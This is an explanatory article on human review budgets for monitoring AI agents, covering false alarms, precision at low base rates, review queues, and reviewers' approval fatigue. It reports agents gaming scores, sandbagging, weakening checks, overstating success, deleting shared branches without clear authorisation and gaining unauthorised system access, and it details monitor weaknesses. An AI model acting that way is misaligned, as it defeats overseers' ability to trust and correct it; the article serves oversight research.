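# Human Review Budgets for Monitoring AI Agents: False Alarms, Quotas and Allocation

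## What is a review budget, and where do people enter the monitoring of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. At each step, the model reads the record so far and produces either text or a call to a tool, such as a command on a computer. The software then adds the tool's result to the record for the next step. Organisations now give such agents whole tasks, from fixing faults in a program to checking a bank's new clients. Agents sometimes do things nobody authorised, so organisations run automated monitors over their activity and have people review what the monitors flag.

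A review budget is the human reviewing time available in a period, or the number of reviews that can be done in that time. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of the code that five coding agents contributed to popular software projects, calls human attention the limiting resource as agents produce more. Reviewers were short of time even before agents wrote any code, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

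### One task, from instruction to response

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the permission system in the company's coding agent, includes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on one body of code. Local branches are stored on the user's machine, and remote branches are stored on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches, though the user may have meant only the local branches.

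An action is a single step, such as running a command or editing a file, so listing the branches and deleting them are separate actions. The trajectory is the full record of the task, with the instructions, the agent's reasoning where the software logs it, the actions and their results. Coding trajectories tend to follow a typical order. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, shows mostly reading and searching at the start, then more editing and building, and very often a final command that commits the work or pushes it to a shared server.

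A full record is something of an ideal, and reviewers cannot later check anything the log leaves out. According to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that handle its new clients would face impractical storage and processing costs, and the data would still be scattered among companies that do not share it.

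An automated monitor, usually a second language model, then scores trajectories or actions for suspicion. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10 with a threshold. Trajectories that score above the threshold are called flagged (or suspected), and those below it unflagged (or unsuspected). Operators can adjust the threshold to match the number of flags their reviewers can handle. Lowering it flags more misbehaviour but also more acceptable work.

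A flag is only a request for someone to look. At AI companies a human reviewer then examines the flagged activity, judges whether it is a cause for concern and decides on a response, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the process. Judging takes material. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, sets out what a reviewer receives for one disputed trajectory:

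- the user's objective and the policy rule that applies
- the disputed stretch of the trajectory, with the tool calls and their outputs
- the state of the environment before and after
- the labels that automated judges gave, and why they disagreed

In the case of the deleted branches, such a packet would show the vague instruction next to the delete command and list the branches that existed beforehand. Without it, the reviewer has to read the raw log, which can be long even for a trivial task. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* cites a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

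If the reviewer finds the deletion acceptable, the case is closed. If not, someone restores the branches from a colleague's copy, if one exists, and may also restrict what the agent can do on the shared server.

### Before the action or after it

By the time a reviewer opens that trajectory, the branches are already gone. Blocking review involves a person earlier, because the software holds an action until someone approves it. This was the default in Claude Code until August 2026, with users asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that each developer faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that users approved 97% of the prompts. An automated check is now the default on individual and team plans. A person steps in when the agent asks for approval, or after the check has blocked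 three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

After some of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic introduced a stricter arrangement for tests of its models' hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an automated classifier blocks any attempt to break out of the test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the classifier has already stopped the action, the person investigates what happened rather than deciding whether to approve it.

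Blocking an action can prevent irreversible harm that later review would come too late to stop. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the need for real-time checks to an action's stakes, its reversibility and how much freedom the agent's design allows. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages. Data theft is also irreversible because, as Pramod and colleagues note, nobody can recall the data once it is out. The case for holding back every action is much weaker in a sealed test environment, because mistakes there are easy to reverse.

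Blocking slows agents down, and Passi and Singh observe that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. It can also miss failures that aren't visible in any single action. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average the speeds for each fly and then across the group. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, and by luck its result fell within the permitted tolerance. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went back over how the agent had reached the number. A person approving the commands one at a time would probably have approved them all.

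Review after the task has ended can catch that kind of failure because the reviewer can read the whole trajectory. It comes too late to prevent the harm, but it can lead to repairs, and it can prevent similar harm later if the organisation changes the agent's permissions, instructions or training.

A middle option is to review actions that have already run while the task is still going, when a quick reviewer can still limit the damage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the delay into three parts: from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In an incident that the AI developer OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor raised its flag within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Another 2.5 hours passed before OpenAI killed the run. Most of the delay therefore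 came after the review began, and a larger review budget would not obviously have shortened that part.

### What the budget counts

The budget for blocking review is counted in actions, while the budget for review after the task is usually counted in trajectories. Both kinds of review use the organisation's reviewer time, but there is no fixed rate for converting between actions, trajectories and minutes of that time.

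Human reviewers took about 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of fabricated information in industrial workflows run by several agents. Trajectory length varies far more than that range suggests. On a standard set of software repair tasks, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found median trajectories of about 40 turns for a smaller model and a little over 70 for a larger one from the same family. One of the longest trajectories in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user keeps adding requests and corrections, had more than 1,000 agent steps.

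If a reviewer needed, say, 15 seconds per step, a 40-step trajectory would take 10 minutes to review and a 1,000-step one would take 250 minutes, 25 times as long. Usage data suggest an even wider spread. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of stretches exceeded 45 minutes by January 2026, about 60 times the median. These figures measure the agent's working time, not review time, but longer work generally leaves more to read.

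The unit used to count a review budget affects what people look at. A weekly target for trajectories gives reviewers a reason to skim the long ones, where an agent has had the most opportunity to go wrong. If the budget is counted in actions, a reviewer may see a delete command without the instruction that would show whether the user wanted it. Minutes best measure the work of reviewing, but nobody knows how many a trajectory will take before opening it.

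### Four outcomes of a flag

If we ignore length, a trajectory is either bad, meaning it contains misbehaviour, or acceptable. The monitor either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad trajectory** | Correct flag | Miss (false negative) |
| **Acceptable trajectory** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass |

Several rates describe how the trajectories fall into these cells. The base rate is the share of all trajectories that are bad. The other three describe the monitor:

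- detection rate (true positive rate) = correct flags ÷ all bad trajectories
- false-alarm rate (false positive rate) = false alarms ÷ all acceptable trajectories
- precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

The false-alarm rate and precision both concern false alarms, but they divide by different totals, and neither can stand in for the other.

An error rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per task. Anthropic tested its automated check on 10,000 real tool calls and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, which is a rate per action. If such errors were independent, a task with 40 harmless actions under the check would have about a 15% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.996⁴⁰), and a task with 1,000 such actions would have about a 98% chance. Errors within one task probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but a small error rate per action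 can still produce a substantial one per task.

In daily operation, an organisation sees only how many trajectories were flagged and how many were not. Reviewing a flagged trajectory shows whether the flag was correct or a false alarm. Misses and correct passes look the same until somebody reviews the unflagged trajectories.

### An invented week

The rest of the argument uses invented numbers. An organisation's agents produce 100,000 trajectories a week, of which 100 are bad, so the base rate is 0.1%. Its reviewers can carry out 500 reviews a week, all after the tasks end. Each review takes 15 minutes regardless of the trajectory's length, which is somewhat longer than the reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* needed. The 500 reviews therefore take 125 hours, the work of a little over three full-time employees.

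The organisation would need 25,000 hours a week, or 625 full-time reviewers, to read every trajectory. Its actual budget covers 0.5% of them, which is still far more than the share of less than 0.01% that Pistillo and colleagues estimate people review at the leading AI companies. If the organisation had no monitor and chose its 500 weekly reviews at random from all 100,000 trajectories, it would find an average of one bad trajectory every two weeks, out of the 200 that occurred in that time.

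In the example, the organisation does not know that 100 trajectories are bad, and it learns of one only when a reviewer opens it. The example also assumes, at first, that reviewer accuracy, the chance that a person who reviews a bad trajectory recognises it as bad, is 100%, and that no reviewer mistakes acceptable work for misbehaviour. Real reviewers tire and make errors, but assuming perfect ones makes it easier to see how the division of the budget alone affects the results.

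The organisation then has to decide which flags people should review if the monitor raises more than 500 a week, and whether to reserve some of the 500 reviews for activity that nobody suspects, which would leave fewer for the flags. To reserve them, it would set a quota, a part of the budget kept for one class of activity, and use it for random review, in which people open unflagged trajectories chosen by chance with known probabilities.

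## Why are most alarms false when misbehaviour is rare?

Suppose the monitor in the invented example has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In one week it flags 80 of the 100 bad trajectories and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable ones. That makes 1,079 flags, more than twice the budget of 500 reviews. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 ÷ 1,079, or 7.4%.

This monitor is capable, since it is 80 times as likely to flag a bad trajectory as an acceptable one. But the agents produce 999 acceptable trajectories for every bad one, so even a small error rate on acceptable work produces more false alarms than true ones, although the monitor catches most misbehaviour.

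### The precision formula

The arithmetic works the same way with shares as with counts. Correct flags make up base rate × detection rate of all trajectories, and false alarms make up (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

In the example, that is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.00999), which again gives 7.4%.

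The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied it to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The paper considered a small installation with a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%.

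The base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title is the tendency to ignore how common a condition is when judging by intuition what a positive result means. He illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems far more than the detection rate does. The same is true in the invented week. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would increase precision only to 9.1%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would increase it to 13.8%. For half the flags to be correct at a detection rate of 80%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,250 acceptable trajectories.

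Overall accuracy, the share of trajectories that the monitor classifies correctly, is a particularly poor guide here. The monitor in the example is about 99% accurate, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

### The same monitor at other base rates

The next table uses the same invented monitor, 100,000 trajectories and 15-minute reviews, and changes only the base rate. The figures in the last column apply if reviewers take the flags in random order.

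| Base rate | Bad trajectories | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Review time per bad trajectory found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 980 | 62% | 24 minutes |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 999 | 7.4% | 3.4 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 31.5 hours |

Reviewers at the first organisation would probably think the monitor was excellent. Reviewers at the third would open about 126 flags for each correct one, and many would call the monitor useless. Half the flags are correct when the base rate is about 1.2%.

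Flags still save reviewers time when precision is low, and the gain over random review is greatest when precision is lowest. At a base rate of 0.01%, reviewers picking trajectories at random would need an average of 2,500 hours to find a bad one, and the monitor makes their search about 80 times as efficient. At a base rate of 2%, random review would take 12.5 hours per find, and the monitor makes the search about 30 times as efficient.

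Precision can also change when the monitor stays the same. If the organisation replaces its agent with one that misbehaves less often, a larger share of flags will be false, and reviewers may wrongly conclude that the monitor has got worse.

### Test sets and AUROC

Developers test monitors on labelled trajectories and include many bad ones, because a detection rate measured on only ten would be too imprecise. If the test trajectories resemble real ones, the detection rate and false-alarm rate may hold in daily use, but precision and accuracy do not, because they depend on the proportion of trajectories that are bad.

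In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets on reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task), aiming for similar numbers of bad and clean examples. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the fewest false alarms of the models tested on 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. It classified 93.4% of the responses correctly and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean ones. If exactly half the responses were bad, that would imply a detection rate of about 89% and a precision of about 98%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the monitor in the invented week would raise 89 correct flags and about 2,200 false alarms, for a precision of 3.9%.

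Many papers summarise a monitor's performance in a single number, the AUROC (or AUC). This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the monitor's threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad trajectory gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

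The AUROC does not depend on the base rate or on the threshold an organisation will use, which it may choose to fit its reviewers' capacity. The AUROC covers false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, but an organisation with rare misbehaviour can work only with the lowest rates, at the far left of the curve.

Two invented monitors each give only two scores, suspicious and not suspicious. The first flags 80% of bad trajectories and 1% of acceptable ones, and the second flags 99% and 20%. The AUROC of such a monitor is (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2, so both have an AUROC of 0.895, but in the invented week the first raises 999 false alarms and the second raises 19,980.

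A pooled score can also hide weak performance on the tasks that matter. The best AUROC in *RH-Detect* was 0.962, for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but the same model scored only 0.878 on the two datasets of multi-step tool use. The four strongest models with full coverage also had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on those two datasets than on the others. Quan and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in length, labelling and several other respects, so tool use alone may not explain the gap.

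A detection rate at a stated low false-alarm rate is more useful for planning reviews. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of shortcuts in code generation, methods detected between 68% and 98% of the shortcuts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. One method detected 92% overall but only 71% on tasks where the model could edit the tests that checked its work. The 80% detection rate in the invented example is therefore plausible. At a base rate of 0.1%, even the best method's 98% would give a precision of only about 9%.

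### Measurements on agents

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a dataset called MALT in October 2025 to check whether its own monitors worked. It contains 10,919 trajectories from software and research tasks. METR staff and contractors read 2,690 of them and labelled 1,014 as benign and 1,676 as showing behaviour that could spoil an evaluation.

The mix of trajectories is artificial. In 1,505 of them, the models were told to misbehave, mostly by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Another 103 show reward hacking that nobody asked for, and METR found those by looking for odd scores and suspicious keywords. METR says that the frequency of the labels is not a meaningful measure of the base rate.

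In METR's tests, the best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, roughly what METR's researchers thought they could handle during an evaluation, the monitors detected 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. For 103 hacking trajectories and 1,014 benign ones, the reward-hacking detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate give about 90 correct flags and 51 false alarms, which a small team could check. In the invented week, the same rates would give 87 correct flags and 4,995 false alarms, a precision of 1.7%.

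A dataset of this size is too small to confirm the very low false-alarm rates needed when misbehaviour is rare. If a monitor wrongly flagged none of the 1,014 benign trajectories, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That would mean about 300 false alarms in the invented week. MALT has another 8,229 trajectories that METR presumes benign but has not checked, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A good monitor would flag many of the mislabelled trajectories, and those correct flags would be counted as false alarms.

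In METR's main tests, monitors also have to tell misbehaviour from entirely benign work, but real agents often fail without misbehaving. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested monitors on the harder task of telling misbehaviour from ordinary failure. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it saw a score based on the share of orders it had marked complete. It could raise the score by doing the work, or by dropping orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence. Software then replayed each trajectory to check whether the agent had used one of those tricks, so the labels did not depend on anyone's judgement.

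A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 trajectories without any prompting to cheat. They included 14 attempts to game the score, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Kezendirane designed the task so that both cheating and failure would be common, which makes this an artificial base rate too. The monitors differed widely:

| Monitor | Gaming attempts flagged | Honest failures flagged | AUROC |
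|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |

The AUROC here compares gaming attempts only with the 29 honest failures whose score exceeded their real progress. Rewording the small monitor's prompt reduced one kind of error but increased the other, while the more capable model did better. The estimates are rough because there were only 14 gaming attempts, all from one small agent, so the 95% interval for Gemini's AUROC runs from 0.66 to 0.93. One false alarm in 35 is nearly 3%, and the interval for that rate reaches 15%.

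Developers can badly underestimate the number of false alarms if their test set contains no honest failures. Suppose a fifth of the acceptable trajectories in the invented week are honest failures, and the monitor flags 4% of those but only 0.25% of the successes. The monitor then raises 799 false alarms on failures and 200 on successes, or 999 in all. A developer who had tested it only on successes would have expected 250.

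Base rates also vary between agents doing the same work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested several models on 97 tasks and counted the runs in which each reached its answer without doing the work. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet each did so in about one run in eight, and OpenAI's GPT-Sol did so in half. Manual checks confirmed all 63 of these verdicts for Sonnet and GPT-Sol, but perfect precision when cheating is this common doesn't guarantee good precision when it is rare. In a separate test, the same detector wrongly flagged 2 of 45 runs in which the agent had legitimately produced the answer by executing code. Forty-five runs are too few for a firm estimate, but a false-alarm rate of that size would produce about 4,400 false alarms in the invented week.

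*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to providing a natural base rate. The study, by the AI research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions in which nobody asked the agents to misbehave. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, the public collection of users' sessions, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. Zhang measured two behaviours, weakening the checks on the agent's work without permission and overstating its success, and counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

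In SWE-chat, severe weakening of checks appeared in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overstatement in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% of 3,671 and 0.1% of 3,627. The 2% and 0.1% rows in the earlier table are therefore realistic, at least for single behaviours. Within SWE-chat, one user's sessions contained almost half of the cases of severe weakening of checks, possibly because that user had written explicit code review rules that the agents could break.

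A language model labelled the sessions, following instructions that Zhang had refined by reading samples, and a second model then argued against each severe verdict. The results are therefore flag rates, which can be much higher than the rate of actual misbehaviour. In the invented week, the monitor flags 1.08% of trajectories when only 0.1% are bad, so treating the flag rate as the base rate would overstate misbehaviour more than tenfold. If Zhang's judge wrongly marked 1% of acceptable sessions as severe, about half of the 1.9% marked severe would be false alarms. The results for Transluce's own sessions suggest a smaller error, because a rate that rounds to 0.0% of 3,671 sessions means at most one false alarm. The judge may still make more mistakes in sessions with elaborate review rules, where it has more to misread.

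### What sets off false alarms

Ordinary failure is an obvious cause of false alarms, because it can produce the same visible result as cheating. Kezendirane scripted two trajectories with six orders each. In one, the agent entered all six, made mistakes in three and marked everything complete. In the other, it handled three correctly and removed the other three from its list. Both ended with a perfect score and half the work done. Only the sequence of actions distinguishes them, so a monitor that treats every gap between score and achievement as cheating will flag both.

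Some false alarms can't be excused this way. In a second set of trajectories, with 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes, the small monitor flagged failures only slightly more often than successes. Nearly all the failures it flagged had scores below the agent's real progress, so inflated scores don't explain most of these flags.

Authorised but unusual actions are hard to classify because whether an action counts as misbehaviour often depends on whether it was permitted. Skipping a review step is misbehaviour unless the user asked for it. Editing a failing test can be an attempt to hide a fault or a repair of a test that was wrong. In the case of the deleted branches, the command would have been unremarkable if the user had clearly asked the agent to delete the remote branches.

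Reviewers may not be able to settle such questions from the record. A user may have given permission in an earlier conversation or in person. Zhang sometimes could not tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the full codebase. Agents often claimed that a failing test was unrelated to their changes but seldom checked, and the transcript alone could not show whether they were right.

Giving a monitor more information helps only if the monitor can use it. Kezendirane added a summary of what each action had changed, such as which orders the agent had removed. With the first prompt, this led the small monitor to catch 13 gaming attempts instead of 10, but its false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20. In *RH-Detect*, removing the model's written reasoning from the input made one monitor worse and another better.

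Vague policies also produce false alarms, because a monitor may interpret a rule differently from its operators. "Do not cheat", for example, doesn't specify whether a partly hard-coded answer counts. METR acknowledges that its labels can be open to interpretation because they mark attempts at a behaviour, successful or not. It also notes that a model may do something that fits a label, such as giving up early, for benign reasons.

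### Errors and disagreements

A flag is a plain error if anyone who knew the facts and the rule would reject it. Kezendirane's false alarms are plain errors, because the replay showed what the agent had done and the definition of gaming was precise. Competent people disagree about other flags even after reading the same record.

Zhang's instructions to the judge include a case of the second kind. An agent added a link to a web page, deployed the change and reported the link as "verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. A strict reader would say that the agent claimed a check it had not made, while a lenient one would say that it had written the link, seen the update succeed and drawn a fair conclusion. The instructions class this as minor overstatement and a tough call, meaning that repeated judgements would split about evenly. In another session,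 an agent repeatedly overrode the protection on a shared codebase, and the user asked for further changes instead of objecting. The user could have been consenting, or may not have noticed.

Better monitors and fuller records can reduce plain errors, but they do much less to reduce disputed flags, which recur until someone with authority over the policy decides what it means. Until then, precision depends partly on who reviews the flags. If 100 of the 999 false alarms in the invented week were disputed cases, a lenient reviewer would count 80 correct flags and a strict one would count 180, putting the same monitor's precision at 7.4% or 16.7% respectively.

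## What happens to reviewers when false alarms pile up?

In the invented example, reviewing the 999 weekly false alarms would take about 250 hours, and reviewing the 80 correct flags would take another 20. Nobody can tell the two apart before opening them, so reviewers face about 270 hours of work each week, but the organisation has only 125 hours of review time.

### Delay near capacity

A team can fall behind well before flags outnumber reviews. Flags arrive unevenly, and reviewers who have nothing to do on a quiet morning cannot save that time for a busy afternoon. The simplest formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how large the effect is:

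mean time = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of reviews the team can do in a week, and the arrival rate is the number of flags the monitor raises in a week. The result is the average time, in weeks, from a flag to the end of its review. The formula treats the team as one very fast reviewer. It also assumes that flags arrive independently of one another, that review times vary randomly, and that the arrival rate stays below the service rate. With 500 reviews a week, it gives these delays:

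| Flags per week | Capacity used | Mean time to a finished review | In working time (40-hour week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 0.01 week | 24 minutes |
| 450 | 90% | 0.02 week | 48 minutes |
| 490 | 98% | 0.1 week | 4 hours |
| 499 | 99.8% | 1 week | 40 hours |

Going from 450 flags to 490 adds 9% to the work and makes the delay five times as long. The delay figures are rough. Delays close to capacity would be about half as long if every review took exactly 15 minutes, as in the example, and longer if flags came in bursts, for instance after a change to the agent. In both cases the delay climbs steeply as reviewers' spare time runs out, so a manager who keeps reviewers busy every minute will get slow reviews. With blocking review, the agents also sit idle during the delay.

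At 1,079 flags a week, the backlog has no stable average because it grows by 579 flags every week, about 43 of them correct. After four weeks the backlog is 2,316 flags, and a new flag would wait more than four and a half weeks if reviewers worked in order of arrival. Even if the monitor then improved and raised only 450 flags a week, the team would have just 50 reviews a week to spare and would need about 46 weeks to clear the backlog.

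The organisation could hire more reviewers. To cut the mean time to 0.02 week, it would need capacity for 1,129 reviews a week, or about seven full-time reviewers instead of three. It could also ask the existing reviewers to work faster, but with 1,079 reviews to do in 125 hours, they would have less than 7 minutes for each. That is less than the reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* needed, so the team would probably have to skip parts of the record.

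### Searching for something rare

Even without time pressure, people miss things more often when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and study it mostly through visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in laboratory studies can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

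Real screening is often at the low end of that range. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put prevalence well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. It also notes that people in older vigilance research watched for signals that appeared briefly and then vanished, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An agent's trajectory likewise stays available until the reviewer closes it.

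In the invented week, 7.4% of flagged trajectories are bad, which is 74 times the base rate but still below 10%. Reviewing unflagged trajectories is much harder, because only 20 of the 98,921 (0.02%) are bad. If reviewers opened 500 flags at random, about 37 would be bad, and reviewers who missed 40% of those would recognise only 22. That miss rate comes from images, which people usually judge in seconds, so it may not hold for a record that takes 15 minutes to read.

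The effect probably has several causes. People who rarely see a target may demand stronger evidence before they report one, which researchers call a criterion shift. They may also answer "absent" out of habit before they have looked properly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence with 60 members of the public and attributed most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention. These causes call for different remedies, since lowering the criterion would help only people who saw the target and hesitated to report it.

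Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. *Individual differences* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but those figures do not isolate the effect of rarity, because some tumours and weapons would be hard to see however often they appeared.

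Few of the remedies tested for missed rare targets have worked well. *Individual differences* summarises experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having two people search together, forcing people to respond more slowly, and mixing common targets in with the rare ones. Only one improved detection of rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. It interspersed ordinary stretches of work without feedback with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people received feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested catch trials, which are known targets inserted into the work, and found that they did no better than having two people screen each case. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence still had a stronger influence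 than reward.

An organisation could copy the bursts by adding known bad trajectories to the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. In the invented example, planting 25 a week would use 5% of the review budget. The laboratory results suggest that reviewers would then also mark acceptable work as bad more often, and someone would have to spend time investigating each wrong verdict.

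### When the alarm is usually wrong

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to an alarm that has often been false. This problem is separate from rarity because it concerns trust in the alarm, but a monitor with low precision exposes reviewers to both.

A full-time reviewer in the invented organisation does 32 reviews in an eight-hour day. At a precision of 7.4%, about one working day in twelve would have no correct flags. At the earlier base rate of 0.01%, where precision is 0.8%, more than three days in four would have none. The reviewer is right to want good evidence before concluding that an agent did something wrong. The reviewer is also right to expect the next flag to be false, but this expectation does harm when it leads them to judge the flag without reading the record.

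Srikumar and Nguyen write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. They also cite a burnout figure of 71% for staff in security operations centres. Burnout matters in itself and may lead experienced staff to leave, but the figure does not measure how many intrusions those staff missed.

Hospital software has a similar problem, because doctors often override its drug warnings. A doctor who overrides a warning may have ignored it, or may have read it and had a good reason to continue. The override rate alone doesn't show which happened, and figures on people approving AI agents' actions have the same limitation.

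### What approval rates show

A coding agent's permission prompts are like flags from a monitor with a very low threshold, because most of the commands that trigger them are harmless. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The company's later figure, from August 2026, is 97%.

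Either very good or very bad reviewing could produce those rates. Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous. A careful user who rejects every dangerous command and 2% of the safe ones approves 97% of prompts. A careless user who rejects 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%, but stops only 3% of the dangerous commands.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. Users could also keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Approval rates also leave out decisions that users no longer make. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks off or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

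Some evidence suggests that people read plans more closely than individual permission prompts. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Plans appear less often and are easier to judge against what the user wanted. But users may also reject a plan to have it changed, so the gap does not measure attention alone.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so it knew which command the tester should reject. Approving the command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

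Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked it in 937 cases (89%), including 800 where the tester had approved it. The check allowed it in 6 cases where the tester had rejected it.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell over the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue among reviewers of AI agents, but tiredness may not explain the whole decline, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers who had seen few prompts missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

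Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want the automated check to perform better. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, and developers protecting a real database might check more carefully. The result is still strong evidence that asking people for approval does not guarantee that they check what they approve, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest differences in motivation to explain.

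Developers' own accounts are consistent with this evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet and connected tools, and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files.

People who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This difference remained after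 Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on volunteers' reports of their own behavior, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### Fewer prompts and better prompts

If too many requests wear people out, sending fewer should help. Anthropic's sandbox, which lets Claude Code change files only inside its workspace and blocks network access by default, cut permission prompts by 84%. That saves time, but one controlled study gives reason to doubt that users examine the remaining prompts more carefully.

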